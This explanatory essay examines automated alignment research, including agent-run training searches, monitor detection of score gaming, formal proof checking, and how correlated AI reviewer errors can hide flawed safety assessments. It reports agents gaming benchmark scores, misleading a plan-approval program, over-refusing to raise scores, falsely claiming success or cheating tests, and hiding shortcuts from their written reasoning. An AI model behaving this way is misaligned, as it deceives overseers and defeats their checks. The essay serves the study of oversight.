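| Sycophancy | 26% | Users who keep pushing back | 2 times |

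The agents' top-scoring method beat the untrained model on all ten held-out benchmarks, and the methods chosen for further testing kept their advantage on larger models. The methods could have failed any of these tests, so the results are much better evidence than the scores the agents were trying to raise.

The held-out benchmarks test only a narrow kind of generalisation, because the team required each one to test the same mechanism as the scored benchmarks. For deception, that mechanism was lying under pressure. Chen and colleagues regard lying when instructed to as a separate mechanism, which the same fix might not affect.

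### Scores and audits

The most independent test in the study used Petri, an open-source auditing tool that nobody used to choose between methods in the main experiments. In Petri, one AI model invents a scenario and talks to the model under test for several turns, and a judge rates the worst behaviour from 1 to 10, where lower is safer. Models trained with the agents' methods scored better than the untrained models on almost every type of failure and length of conversation.

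The improvement varied a great deal. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* reports that the winning method for prompt injection lowered the audit score from 8.7 to 2.1. The winning method for deception closed 82 per cent of the benchmark gap but lowered the audit score only from 7.5 to 5.7, which is a little over a quarter of the audit gap if 1 is a perfect score. The audit is stricter, since one bad moment determines the rating of a whole conversation, but the contrast shows how much a reported percentage depends on the test.

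The method with the highest benchmark score also wasn't always the safest in the audit. For deception, a mid-ranked method did about as well in the audit as the winner. In another experiment, agents could train only methods that an AI judge considered surprising. Their sycophancy method beat the original winner on the benchmarks but was barely safer than the untrained model in the audit. Their power-seeking method did about as well as the original winner on the benchmarks and was far safer in the audit.

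Claude Sonnet 4.6 both audited and judged the work of other Claude models. Bowkis and colleagues warn that AI systems with shared weights, data and training may make correlated errors. An audit with another company's model would reduce that risk.

The choice of scored benchmarks also mattered. When one team worked on prompt injection with a single benchmark, its winning method closed 71 per cent of the gap on that benchmark and 2 per cent on a second, but widened the gap by 12 per cent on a third. Three larger teams each worked on one jailbreak benchmark, and their winning methods made almost no difference, on average, to scores on unseen benchmarks. Some methods scored well by making the model refuse nearly everything. In one case, the model complied with only 6 per cent of harmless requests. The team detected and rejected such models because it had measured refusals.

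### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas for fixing seven of the ten failures from 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety. Each person had up to eight hours per idea to describe a training method, which the team then implemented and scored. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents needed an average of 6.4 hours of searching to beat it. On three of the seven, no human idea both preserved the model's general abilities and scored above zero, though a method can score zero when only one benchmark fails to improve.

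The conditions favoured the agents, because their result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, while the people could not see a score and revise their ideas. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat the results as a direct comparison, but see them as support for a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods and people refine those methods.

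In Anthropic's shorter account of the study, agents closed 85 per cent of the gap on deception and humans closed 20 per cent. However, the agents' figure averages the best method from each of several runs, while the human figure averages the proposals of six researchers, good and bad. When Anthropic compares the best agent method with the best human one, the agents' method did 20 per cent better. Both methods had the same central idea, to train the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives when asked plainly. A test of whether agents are better at this research would have to let people use the scoring program and make as many attempts as the agents.

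### "Reliably" and "largely preserving"

The study has two versions, the company's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* and a preprint, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. The preprint's title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to failures that researchers already understand well enough to measure. The company's abstract describes the methods as "preserving general capability", while the preprint's says "largely preserving". The preprint's abstract also describes the human methods as "one-shot".

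Chen and colleagues checked for side effects by testing general knowledge, maths and the ability to follow instructions. All ten winning methods lowered scores for following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. The method for reward hacking also lowered the maths score by 10 points. These methods passed because the check rejected only statistically clear losses, and with samples of 200 to 300 questions, a loss had to exceed roughly 11 to 13 points to be clear. The results better fit the narrower claim that Chen and colleagues make for the check, which is that it "rules out a collapse" and does not certify that abilities are unchanged.

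Anthropic nevertheless says in its summary that the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities". Freedman objected to the same kind of inference in the foreign investment example. A real loss can easily go undetected in a small sample, and a fall in all ten cases would be very unlikely if the methods had no effect on following instructions.

### How much cheating the monitor caught

After each run, AI monitors searched the complete record of the agents' work, including their written reasoning, for suspicious cases, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each one. The team excluded 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4 per cent. In 26 cases, an agent had resubmitted the same model, hoping that noise would raise its score. In ten, the training data imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight, an agent had tried to mislead the program that approved its plans. Some cases belonged to more than one group. Only one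 of the 39 methods ranked in the top three for the failure it targeted, and the study reported none of them as a winner.

The explicit rules probably helped. *Aligning Autoresearch*, by researchers at Meta, reports that agents in preliminary experiments rarely gamed the score when their instructions prohibited it. But the 2.4 per cent rate includes only what the monitors detected, and the same paper gives reasons to doubt that AI monitors detect everything.

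Its test for monitors, HackBench, contains 169 long records of agents' work, each including some gaming of the score. The records come from 13 research tasks, one of them based on the April study's published code. A typical record has more than a million characters and 264 commands, only one of which games the score. An AI model inserted most of the gaming into records that had none, because natural examples were too rare and too similar. The best monitor, Claude Opus 5, found 73 per cent of the commands that gamed the score on average, and 70 per cent of the commands it flagged had done so. Opus 4.8, which reviewed the suspicious cases in August, found 55 per cent.

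The August monitors' task was easier in one respect, since they had to identify only the run, not the exact command. Even if they missed half the cases, the true rate would be about 5 per cent, and the winning methods would still have passed tests the agents could not see. The larger uncertainty is about future agents. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic about its monitoring because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal attempted cheating in its reasoning, but it warns that later models may not.

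*BAITBENCH* (2026) measures how often agents cheat on three artificial machine-learning tasks that they can solve honestly or by an optional shortcut. Because the researchers planted the shortcuts themselves, they know what to look for.

### Larger models and an early Opus 4.8

Chen and colleagues also ran two experiments, each a week long, on open models with 32 and 72 billion parameters. In each, twelve agents tried to improve ten kinds of behaviour at once, which only partly matched the original ten failures. The average audit score fell from 6.2 to 4.9 on the smaller model and from 6.5 to 4.3 on the larger one. The agents were optimising the Petri score itself, so Petri was no longer an independent check.

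Refusing too much was again a way to score higher. On the 32-billion-parameter model, the best accepted method had an overall score of 21.6, while a rejected one reached 48.0. The rejected method did better on nine of the ten behaviours, but it also made the model refuse more harmless requests. Of the 73 methods the team rejected on this model, 69 failed the check for excessive refusals. Without that check, the agents' best score would have more than doubled, and the winning model would have been less useful.

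In August, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Opus 4.8 in a production experiment that went better than the one in April. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set had around 2,400 examples and closed 65 per cent of the gap to a perfect audit score, compared with 72 per cent for the released Opus 4.8. Anthropic says this was roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production alignment procedure.

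That comparison is generous, because the production procedure must address much more than ten failures. The early model had also already received some alignment-related training. The agent was again optimising the Petri score, and Chen and colleagues report no held-out test result for this model. They did not check whether the improvement would last through extensive further training on other tasks, which a developer would need to know before using the method. Sonnet 5 was also only slightly weaker than its student, scoring 156 on a general capability index against the student's 158. The experiment shows that an agent can quickly improve a production model's score on a chosen audit, but it is weaker evidence that agents could align successors far more capable than themselves.

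### The case for starting with scored tasks

Chen and colleagues consider this kind of research comparatively safe to automate. They accept Bowkis and colleagues' warning about hard-to-supervise tasks, but reply that their own study uses benchmarks rather than human judgement to decide whether a fix works. The company's version calls the judge "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human", while the preprint refers to "pre-specified benchmarks or evaluations".

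The preprint's wording is more accurate. People chose the benchmarks and checked them by reading about 25 questions and 25 answers from each, and AI judges did some of the scoring. Fixing the measure in advance prevents an agent from persuading a reviewer to accept a method that failed, but the agent can still exploit the measure, as the April agents did.

Another objection is that a benchmark is only a proxy for alignment, so meeting a preset target cannot show that it was the right target. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper by Bowkis and colleagues, one contributor compared this to aviation in the 1980s and 1990s, when aircraft flew into the ground while the autopilot did exactly what its specification required. More testing against that specification would not have revealed the problem. Specialists in human behaviour had to explain how pilots misunderstood what the automation was doing.

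Chen and colleagues concede much of this. They describe their evaluations as proxies for misbehaviour in real use, and they point out that new or very rare failures may have no benchmark. The audits and the refusal problem show that the objection also applies to failures that do have benchmarks. Still, the objection is a stronger argument against treating a high score as proof of safety than against letting agents search for fixes. A developer can use agents to find a better treatment for sycophancy without concluding that the treated model is safe in general.

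If agents take over the search, people will need to supply many good benchmarks. Wen and colleagues expect designing evaluations to become the main bottleneck in alignment research. *Aligning Autoresearch* found that agents were not yet good at this, although its benchmarks tested research skills rather than alignment. Without guidance, an agent built a benchmark so easy that the same AI model scored 90 out of 100 on it. When a person specified the topic in one sentence, the model scored 84 on the new benchmark. When a person gave detailed instructions and selected the source material, the score fell to 43.5. AI reviewers also found faults that a score could not reveal, including answers that had leaked into the files given to the model.

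Anthropic has published the code for both of its studies, but nobody appears to have published an independent replication of either as of early December 2026. Meta's researchers used the April task to study gaming, not to check the 0.97 result.

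## AI-produced results that others can check

While Anthropic's studies still lacked an independent replication, mathematicians re-proved a more surprising AI-produced result within weeks. It concerns how much work it takes to multiply two matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. The obvious method takes about n³ multiplications for two n × n matrices. The exponent of matrix multiplication, ω, is the smallest power of n that any method can approach. It cannot be below 2, because the answer has n² entries, and many researchers expected it to be exactly 2. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that OpenAI released an AI-generated proof on 2 October 2026 that ω is at most 9/4, and another on 24 November that it is exactly 9/4.

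### Two ways to check a theorem

An upper bound on ω means that a fast method exists, so one way to prove the bound is to produce the method. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply two 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Anyone can confirm that his method works by expanding the algebra. The entries can be blocks of larger matrices, so applying the method repeatedly to smaller blocks gives an exponent of log₂ 7, or about 2.81.

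OpenAI's October proof showed that a method achieving 9/4 exists but did not construct one. Pass (2026) constructed one four weeks later in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*. The basic step uses c multiplications to find the products of one polynomial A with each of the c + 1 polynomials P₁, P₂, …, P₍c+1₎. Pass multiplies A by the differences P₁ − zP₂, P₂ − zP₃ and so on, shifts each result by one more power of z than the last, and adds them up. The middle terms cancel, leaving A·P₁ − zᶜ·A·P₍c+1₎. If c is large enough, the two remaining terms occupy separate powers of z, so one can read off A·P₁ and then work out the other products in turn.

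This saves nothing by itself, because each difference is slightly longer than the original polynomials. But the sum has a gap between its two terms, and Pass uses the gap to compute part of one more product, generalising a construction from OpenAI's proof. Repeating the step in many variables brings the exponent arbitrarily close to 9/4. The algorithm is useless in practice because its hidden constants are enormous, but it is an excellent check, because it gives a reader who follows Pass's algebra a reason to believe the bound without relying on OpenAI's argument or the system that wrote it.

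The November result is that every possible method, including those nobody has thought of, needs an exponent of at least 9/4, so no example can confirm it. Its 111-page proof shows that a faster method could be used to compress certain networks repeatedly until they were smaller than a separate theorem allows. OpenAI formalised the exponent in Lean, a proof checker.

Lean takes definitions, a theorem and a proof written in a formal language, and tests whether each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The test is the same whether a person or an AI system wrote the proof. A second program, Comparator, confirms that the proof establishes exactly the stated theorem and relies only on Lean's three standard axioms. Without that check, a proof could assume its own conclusion as an extra axiom.

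People still have to read the statement. Maier describes the matrix multiplication statement as short and readable. It defines a program as a sequence of additions, subtractions and multiplications, counts each operation as one unit, and defines the exponent as the lowest growth rate that such programs can achieve. If the definition had counted the wrong operations, Lean would have accepted a valid proof of an irrelevant theorem. The statement differs in one way from the manuscript's theorem, which also allows division. This matters little, because Strassen showed in 1973 that removing division doesn't change the exponent over infinite fields, but a person had to notice the difference and know why it matters little.

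OpenAI has produced a proof that the equations for fluid motion can break down. Scientific American reports that under those equations a fluid's speed can become infinite, and that certification in Lean "all but guarantees" that the proof is correct. But formal verification doesn't settle the question "did I write down the right thing?", as a reader noted in a comment on *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026), a post about the proof. Another commenter estimated that the Lean version took one or two million dollars of computing, so producing a formal proof can be expensive even when rerunning the check is not.

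Formal proofs leave readers with much less to judge. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes a release in which one file lists twelve main results, the location of each formal statement and the axioms it uses. Someone who wants to know what the release proves can read twelve statements instead of 249 pages. OpenAI's unformalised work has been less reliable. In October the company withdrew three manuscripts in algebraic geometry after a sign error was found.

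### Where the elliptic-curve seeds came from

Anyone can reproduce a second result from October with a short program, so it needed no proof checker. Much of the web's security relies on elliptic curves that the US standards agency NIST published in 2000. Each curve comes from a 20-byte seed. A standard function called SHA-1 scrambles the seed, and the output determines one of the curve's coefficients.

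This procedure was meant to show that nobody had designed the curve to be weak. Anyone could scramble the seed again and confirm that it gave the published coefficient, and the standard called the curves "verifiably" random. But the check covered only the step from seed to curve. The National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the seeds without explanation, and critics worried that it might have tried a great many seeds until one gave a curve with a secret weakness. The check was sound, but like a Lean proof of the wrong statement, it did not address the main concern.

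The usual story was that Jerry Solinas of the NSA had made the seeds for the ECDSA curves from a joke sentence. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) quotes a recollection that the sentence was something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". In 2023 the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda offered a bounty for the answer. Claude found that the seeds instead came from drand48, an ordinary random number generator, started from the computer's clock.

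*The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (Valsorda, 2026) describes a separate program that Valsorda wrote to check this. The program starts the generator from a time in seconds, takes 20 bytes at a time as a possible seed, and rejects any that fail the standard's tests. Six starting times reproduce the seeds of ten published curves. For example, starting the generator from 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997 gives the seed of P-256, one of the most widely used curves, on the 1,842nd try.

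Coincidence can't plausibly explain the result. There were about 2²⁶ seconds in 1997 and 1998, and the longest successful search took about 7,000 tries, which is less than 2¹³. That makes fewer than 2³⁹ candidates out of 2¹⁶⁰ possible seeds, so the chance of matching even one particular seed by luck is below one in 2¹²¹. People can accept the answer without knowing how Claude found it and without trusting Claude or Anthropic.

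About half of the acceptable seeds that the program generates never appeared in the standard, and Valsorda found no rule that explains the omissions, so somebody might have been choosing among the seeds. Valsorda calculated that such a person, even if free to pick any second in those two years and any of the first 16 candidates, would have had only about 2³⁰ options. The best-known proposal for planting a weakness needed 2⁷⁰, about a trillion times as many. Someone with 2³⁰ options could still have aimed for a weakness that affects one curve in a billion, but cryptographers would then have had to miss that weakness for more than 25 years.

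This calculation is the most useful part of the case for alignment researchers to copy. Valsorda put a limit on how much the details he left unexplained could affect the conclusion.

### What outsiders would need for an alignment result

Both of these problems are what Bowkis and colleagues call crisp tasks, meaning that success is verifiable and experts reliably agree on the answer. An alignment study usually combines crisp tasks, such as measuring whether a training method lowers the score on a deception benchmark, with fuzzy tasks that require judgment, such as deciding whether that score implies the trained model will deceive people less in ordinary use.

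A rerun by outsiders is the closest counterpart to a proof checker for the crisp part. Outsiders need the code, the training data and the test questions to see whether they get the same score. With the trained model, they can also run tests that the original researchers did not choose. They need the record of every attempt, including failures, to judge how much luck contributed to the best score. A rerun is a weaker check than a proof because it repeats any flaw in the test. Outsiders who had rerun NOTEARS on its original simulations would have confirmed its high scores without discovering that it was exploiting the variances.

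Open materials are most useful when they let outsiders run their own experiments. *why do models task game* examines why models, mainly DeepSeek v4 Pro, satisfy the check on a coding task without doing the work properly. In one task, a model has to make a dashboard chart appear in under 150 milliseconds, as measured by a script. The study suggests that a general tendency to bluff may explain why several kinds of bad behaviour go together, including overconfident answers about a command-line tool that does not exist. It also raises the possibility that some developers give all these problems a higher priority than others do, which would make developer priorities a confounder. Comparing more models could not easily separate the two explanations, but an experiment could. Because the study's test environments are public, another team could train a model only to stop bluffing about made-up tools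 and see whether it also games fewer coding tasks.

### Safety cases and lists of assumptions

The fuzzy part needs a written argument that outsiders can challenge. Engineers in industries such as nuclear power use a format called a safety case. It consists of claims about what is supposed to be true, evidence from tests and other observations, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claims. A large claim usually rests on several smaller ones, each with its own evidence. Most of the assumptions are in the argument, so a reader who looks only at the results will miss them.

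Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) has much of this structure. It supports its claim that the model has only weak abilities to deceive on complex tasks with three evaluations of the model's capacity for sabotage. It then adds that Anthropic lacks high confidence in its elicitation, meaning its efforts to get the model to perform at its best, so a low score could mean either that the model cannot deceive or that the testers did not bring the ability out. The report then considers whether deception by the model could have distorted the evidence. Its list of ways the model could cause catastrophic harm begins with deliberately poor work on safety research, the risk most relevant to automated alignment. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has about three pages on the key assumptions behind its assessment of whether people could lose control of the model.

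For example, suppose an agent reports that a training method makes a model deceive its users less. As evidence, it offers a test in which the model gave in to pressure and lied in 40 per cent of conversations before training and 10 per cent afterwards. Inferring the claim from these figures requires at least seven assumptions.

| Assumption | How outsiders could test it |
|---|---|
| The fall is not due to luck or to picking the best attempt | Train again from several random starting points and use new questions |
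| The method caused the fall | Train a copy on the same amount of unrelated data and compare |
| The test counts lies, not honest mistakes, and refusals do not hide them | Ask the same questions without pressure to see what the model knows, and count refusals |
| The judge marks the answers correctly | Have people and another company's model mark a sample |
| The model does not behave better because it recognises the test | Make the test look like ordinary use and compare |
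| Lying under pressure is the kind of deception that matters | Test other kinds, such as lying on instruction |
| The effect lasts | Train the model further on other tasks and test again |

Outsiders with the code and the model could settle the first four at modest cost. They could also put a limit on how much an error could change the result, as Valsorda did. If a sample shows that the judge gets at most 5 per cent of conversations wrong, the true rate was at least 35 per cent before training and is at most 15 per cent now, so the method still has a large effect.

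There is no similar limit for the fifth assumption. If the model recognises every test, the effect in ordinary use could be zero. Disguising the tests better makes this less likely but does not rule it out. An agent that designs the test can also give it away in ways a human researcher probably would not. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that names a file scheming_test.py, which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. They add that models can sometimes identify who wrote a text from clues too subtle for a reviewer to check.

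Whoever makes the claim can also narrow it. "The model lies less under pressure in tests like these" depends on only the first four assumptions. That may be enough for a developer choosing between two training methods, but one deciding whether to let the model work unsupervised needs all seven. Listing the assumptions makes it harder to publish evidence for the narrow claim and then rely on the broad one. It also gives critics specific assumptions to challenge, as it did in causal discovery.

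A list cannot include an assumption that nobody has thought of. For example, people who monitor a model by reading its written reasoning assume that it cannot easily control what the reasoning reveals. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an older Google model, has more of this control than any current model, and that nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark for measuring it did not yet exist. Assessors should therefore expect to revisit old safety cases when new tests appear.

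### Why an agent's own account is not enough

Asking an agent whether its method worked is quicker than checking all this, but its answer may be false. Researchers have measured how often this happens by giving models coding tasks that are impossible to complete, so that any report of success is false. Bowkis and colleagues report that, on such tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 lied about having finished in 29 per cent of samples, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time by default. The two figures measure different behaviour, so they cannot be used to rank the models. They also come from an extreme case, since models seem to misbehave more on harder tasks. But alignment research includes unsolved problems, and an agent may well be given one that has no solution.

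*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a December report that the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely than earlier models to cheat on complex tasks.

Even a low rate of false success claims can matter a great deal when most ideas fail. Suppose agents try 1,000 ideas, of which 50 work, and they report all 50 correctly. If they also claim success for 2 per cent of the 950 failures, 19 of their 69 reported successes will be false, which is more than a quarter. At 29 per cent, they would report about 275 false successes, more than five for every real one. A developer who follows up only the reported successes will encounter false reports much more often than the agents' overall error rate suggests.

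Audits of AI-written papers support checking the code and logs behind them. *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (Beel, Kan and Baumgart, 2025) tested an early system that produces whole papers. Coding errors caused 42 per cent of its experiments to fail, and some of its papers contained invented numerical results. That system is now old, and such crude failures are probably much rarer today. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) looked for subtler faults in two such systems, including leaked test data and reporting only the most favourable results. These faults were far easier to detect with the code and the logs of the whole process than from the finished paper alone.

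The logs include the agent's written reasoning, which often reveals cheating that the final report leaves out. Developers can destroy this source of evidence by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. According to the passage of Google's safety report that Cheng quotes, words associated with such shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent during training, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

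If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26 per cent, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The model mentioned about 89 of the first 100 and 80 of the final 126, so the number it did not mention rose from about 11 to 46. In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change, although it comes from only one pair of runs.

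Google detected the shortcuts that the model left out of its reasoning because it looked for them in the solutions. A developer who searched only the reasoning would have seen the model mention cheating less and less often, and would probably have concluded that the training was working.

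## Alignment conclusions that rest on judgement

Google could look for shortcuts in the solutions themselves, but nobody has a comparable way to check that a new model is safe to deploy. This is the conclusion developers most need, and they have to judge it from other evidence. Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI agents could produce a large and convincing body of evidence for a badly wrong safety assessment, even if none of the agents is trying to deceive anyone.

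### How a wrong assessment gets through

Their argument, which appeared in May 2026, starts from the fact that researchers cannot safely measure alignment itself and have to rely on proxies. These include honesty benchmarks, experiments on models trained to misbehave, and probes, which are simple programs that read a property such as truthfulness from a model's internal activity. Someone then has to decide what the results imply about the model's behaviour after deployment, which is a hard-to-supervise task. If reviewers tend to make a certain mistake, they will approve research that contains it, whether a person or an agent did the work. Agents that learn from reviewers' verdicts will learn the mistake too.

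In most sciences, later work eventually corrects such errors. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, the medium through which nineteenth-century physicists thought light travelled. They had reason to believe in it, since every other wave they knew of needed a medium. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for signs of the Earth's motion through the aether and found none, but physicists gave it up only after Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905. The delay did little harm. But a developer who wrongly believes that a model is safe may deploy it long before anyone finds the error, and people could then discover the error from how the model behaves.

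*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for colleagues at the AI Security Institute, argues that someone trying to make a model more capable can usually try an idea, observe the outcome and adjust. It concludes that where alignment researchers cannot safely do the same, agents may speed up their work less than they speed up the development of more capable models.

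This part of the argument is strongest for models whose first serious failure could be irreversible. Today's models often fail in small ways, and developers learn from those failures. Bowkis and colleagues accept that misbehaviour in current models is often easy to catch, because the models tend to state their intentions in their written reasoning or act in obviously deceptive ways. They doubt that methods developed on these models will still work on much more capable ones.

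Alignment research also requires judgement before the conclusion. An agent that tries to provoke a model into misbehaving has to choose which behaviours to look for, how to build the test, how to interpret an ambiguous conversation and what to report. If agents also start designing the measures of success, a flaw in one measure will affect every study that tries to improve its score on it.

### Five reasons why the errors may be well hidden

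Human researchers also make errors that reviewers miss. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why errors in AI-produced research may be harder to find, and some of these reasons have stronger evidence than others.

| Reason | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Training for human approval leaves the errors that reviewers miss | An experiment with human reviewers |
| Agents make mistakes unlike human ones | Individual examples |
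| Agents' errors are more correlated than people's | Large studies, mostly of questions with fixed answers |
| Agents produce more work than people can review carefully | Clear for the volume, indirect for its effect on review |
| Future solutions may rely on arguments that people cannot follow | None yet |

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which people had a few minutes to judge a model's answers to reading and programming questions. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards a model for answers that people approve of. In the experiment, RLHF made the answers more persuasive but not more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming ones. The reviewers were short of time, as people reviewing thousands of agents'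 reports would be.

The April study at Anthropic, in which agents gamed the score in ways that none of the researchers had predicted, may be the best example of mistakes unlike human ones. The researchers did find those tricks, though, so such mistakes don't necessarily stay hidden.

Correlated errors have the most evidence. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average. Each question had three wrong answers, so random choices would have matched a third of the time. In a second collection of 349 models, the figure was 42 per cent, against 13 per cent for random choices. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

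Some of this agreement may be harmless. A few wrong answers tempt everyone, and two models that answer correctly will both be marked wrong if the answer key is mistaken. But *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend using a measure that allows for differences in accuracy, and the models' errors were only slightly more similar on harder questions. Neither study shows that models' errors are more correlated than those of human researchers. The closest comparison, which Kim and colleagues cite, is Wenger and Kenett's study of creative tasks, in which different models' responses were much more alike than different people's.

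A second reviewer is less useful if its errors are correlated with the first one's. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the share of false claims that two reviewers both accept as

p₁p₂ + ρ × √[p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)],

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares that each accepts and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose each accepts 10 per cent of false claims. If their errors are independent, both accept 1 per cent, so the second reviewer catches nine out of ten of the first one's mistakes. With a correlation of 0.3, both accept 3.7 per cent, and the second reviewer catches only about six in ten.

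One remedy is to choose reviewers from different model families. Gorbett and colleagues tested this on 15 open models, using probes to read whether each model treated a claim as true. With one type of probe, mixing families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another type, this share rose slightly, from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent. It is still sensible to have another company's model audit an agent's work, but this may help less than one would expect.

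Adding more reviewers doesn't solve the problem either. Gorbett and colleagues cite a 2026 finding by Kohli that a panel of nine leading models provides only about as much information as two independent votes. In the simplest statistical model, n reviewers whose errors have correlation ρ are equivalent to n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)ρ] independent ones. Nine reviewers are equivalent to two if ρ is about 0.44, and at that correlation even a thousand would be equivalent to fewer than 2.3.

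### Ten favourable papers

A safety assessment can be wrong even if every paper behind it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide some evidence that a new agent is safe. Suppose an assessor starts with even odds, and each paper's result is three times as likely if the agent is safe as if it is unsafe. If the papers are independent, the odds that the agent is safe rise to 59,049 to one (3¹⁰).

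Now suppose that all ten papers rest on one assumption, which has a 10 per cent chance of being false. If it is false, all ten papers will be favourable whether or not the agent is safe. If it is true, each paper will always be favourable for a safe agent and will be favourable a third of the time for an unsafe one. A safe agent will therefore get ten favourable papers. An unsafe agent will get them with probability 0.9 × (1/3)¹⁰ + 0.1, which is just over 0.1. The chance that the agent is unsafe is therefore about 0.1 ÷ 1.1, or 9 per cent, which is more than 5,000 times the first estimate.

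| Favourable papers | Chance of "unsafe" if independent | Chance of "unsafe" if all share the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 29% |
| 3 | 3.6% | 12% |
| 10 | 0.002% | 9.1% |
| 100 | practically zero | 9.1% |

After the first few papers, more of the same kind add almost nothing. Testing the assumption would help far more. If an experiment reduced the chance that it is false from 10 to 1 per cent, the chance that the agent is unsafe would fall to about 1 per cent. It would fall about as far if the papers were split into two groups of five that relied on separate assumptions, each 10 per cent likely to be false. Similarly, the case against smoking was strong because its many lines of evidence had different weaknesses.

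An unbroken run of good results can be a warning. Suppose that when the assumption is true, a safe agent gets a favourable paper only 90 per cent of the time and an unsafe agent does so 30 per cent of the time. Each favourable paper is still three-to-one evidence that the agent is safe, but even a safe agent would get ten out of ten only about a third of the time. The run is then evidence that the assumption is false, and the chance that the agent is unsafe rises to about 19 per cent.

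In Bowkis and colleagues' example, all the papers assume that the persona selection model is the right way to understand an agent's behaviour. The theory is roughly that training selects one of the many characters a model has learned to imitate. Papers may also share a method, come from copies of one agent, or pass the same biased reviewers. Comparing papers in pairs will not always reveal these connections. In the earlier example, a lamp's state was independent of either of its two switches alone but fixed by both together, and errors in three papers can be related in the same way. The connections can also change. If a new agent learned to manipulate its own training, every paper that had assumed agents could not do this would fail at the same time.

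One reader of the paper replied online that people will give AI-produced research less weight because they will know that some of it is poor. The reader expected them to stay closer to their initial opinions, so that the main harm would be lost productivity rather than false confidence. This is a reasonable prediction about a few papers, but discounting each paper does not help if agents can write as many as they like. Suppose a cautious assessor treats each paper as favouring "safe" by only 1.2 to one. Ten papers then leave a 14 per cent chance that the agent is unsafe, which is more cautious than the correct 9 per cent, but a hundred papers would reduce it to about 1 in 80 million. The assessor therefore has to limit the combined weight of all papers that share an assumption.

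To do that, someone must know what different papers have in common. Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing Bayesian belief networks from engineers who write safety cases. These are diagrams of arrows with probabilities attached, mathematically much like causal graphs, and they can show that several papers depend on one assumption. But an assessor can draw only the connections that somebody has noticed. Asking an agent to choose a few key papers would simplify the diagram, but the assessor would then have to trust the agent's choice.

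### Judging the work and judging its source

Carlsmith is more hopeful about much of this research because people can check it by experiment. Carlsmith calls research empirical if people can evaluate it with experiments or new data, as in biology or physics, and conceptual if they can evaluate it only by thinking and arguing about it. The distinction depends on how people can check a result, not on how much thought it took. Relativity was a great conceptual achievement, but it does not count as conceptual research in this sense because others could test its predictions and check its mathematics.

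Much alignment research is empirical by this definition. For example, researchers have trained models to write insecure code and measured how their other behaviour changed. Such experiments are faster to run than those in biology, and often need less computing power than developing a new model. Research into new kinds of threat, overall strategies and safety cases is more often conceptual. People have a much weaker record of reaching agreement in conceptual fields, such as philosophy and long-range forecasting. Carlsmith therefore proposes automating empirical research first and using it to find better ways of checking conceptual research.

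Bowkis and colleagues would agree that safety cases are the hard part, and Carlsmith accepts that combining varied evidence into an accurate estimate of risk is partly conceptual. They disagree about how much of the other work involves the same kind of judgement. Reviewers can check the important decisions in an agent's experiment if there are only a few, but they can't check them all if small decisions throughout the code and analysis affect the conclusion.

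Carlsmith also distinguishes between evaluating an output and evaluating the process that produced it. Someone unsure about a string theory textbook could try to follow its arguments, or ask about its authors' reputation and how other physicists had reviewed it. Most real evaluations do some of both. Carlsmith imagines a detective who believes an alibi because it is detailed and consistent. Detail and consistency are good evidence only if the suspect could not have invented such a story. Similarly, a clear and thorough research report is weaker evidence of careful work when it comes from an agent that can write one about anything.

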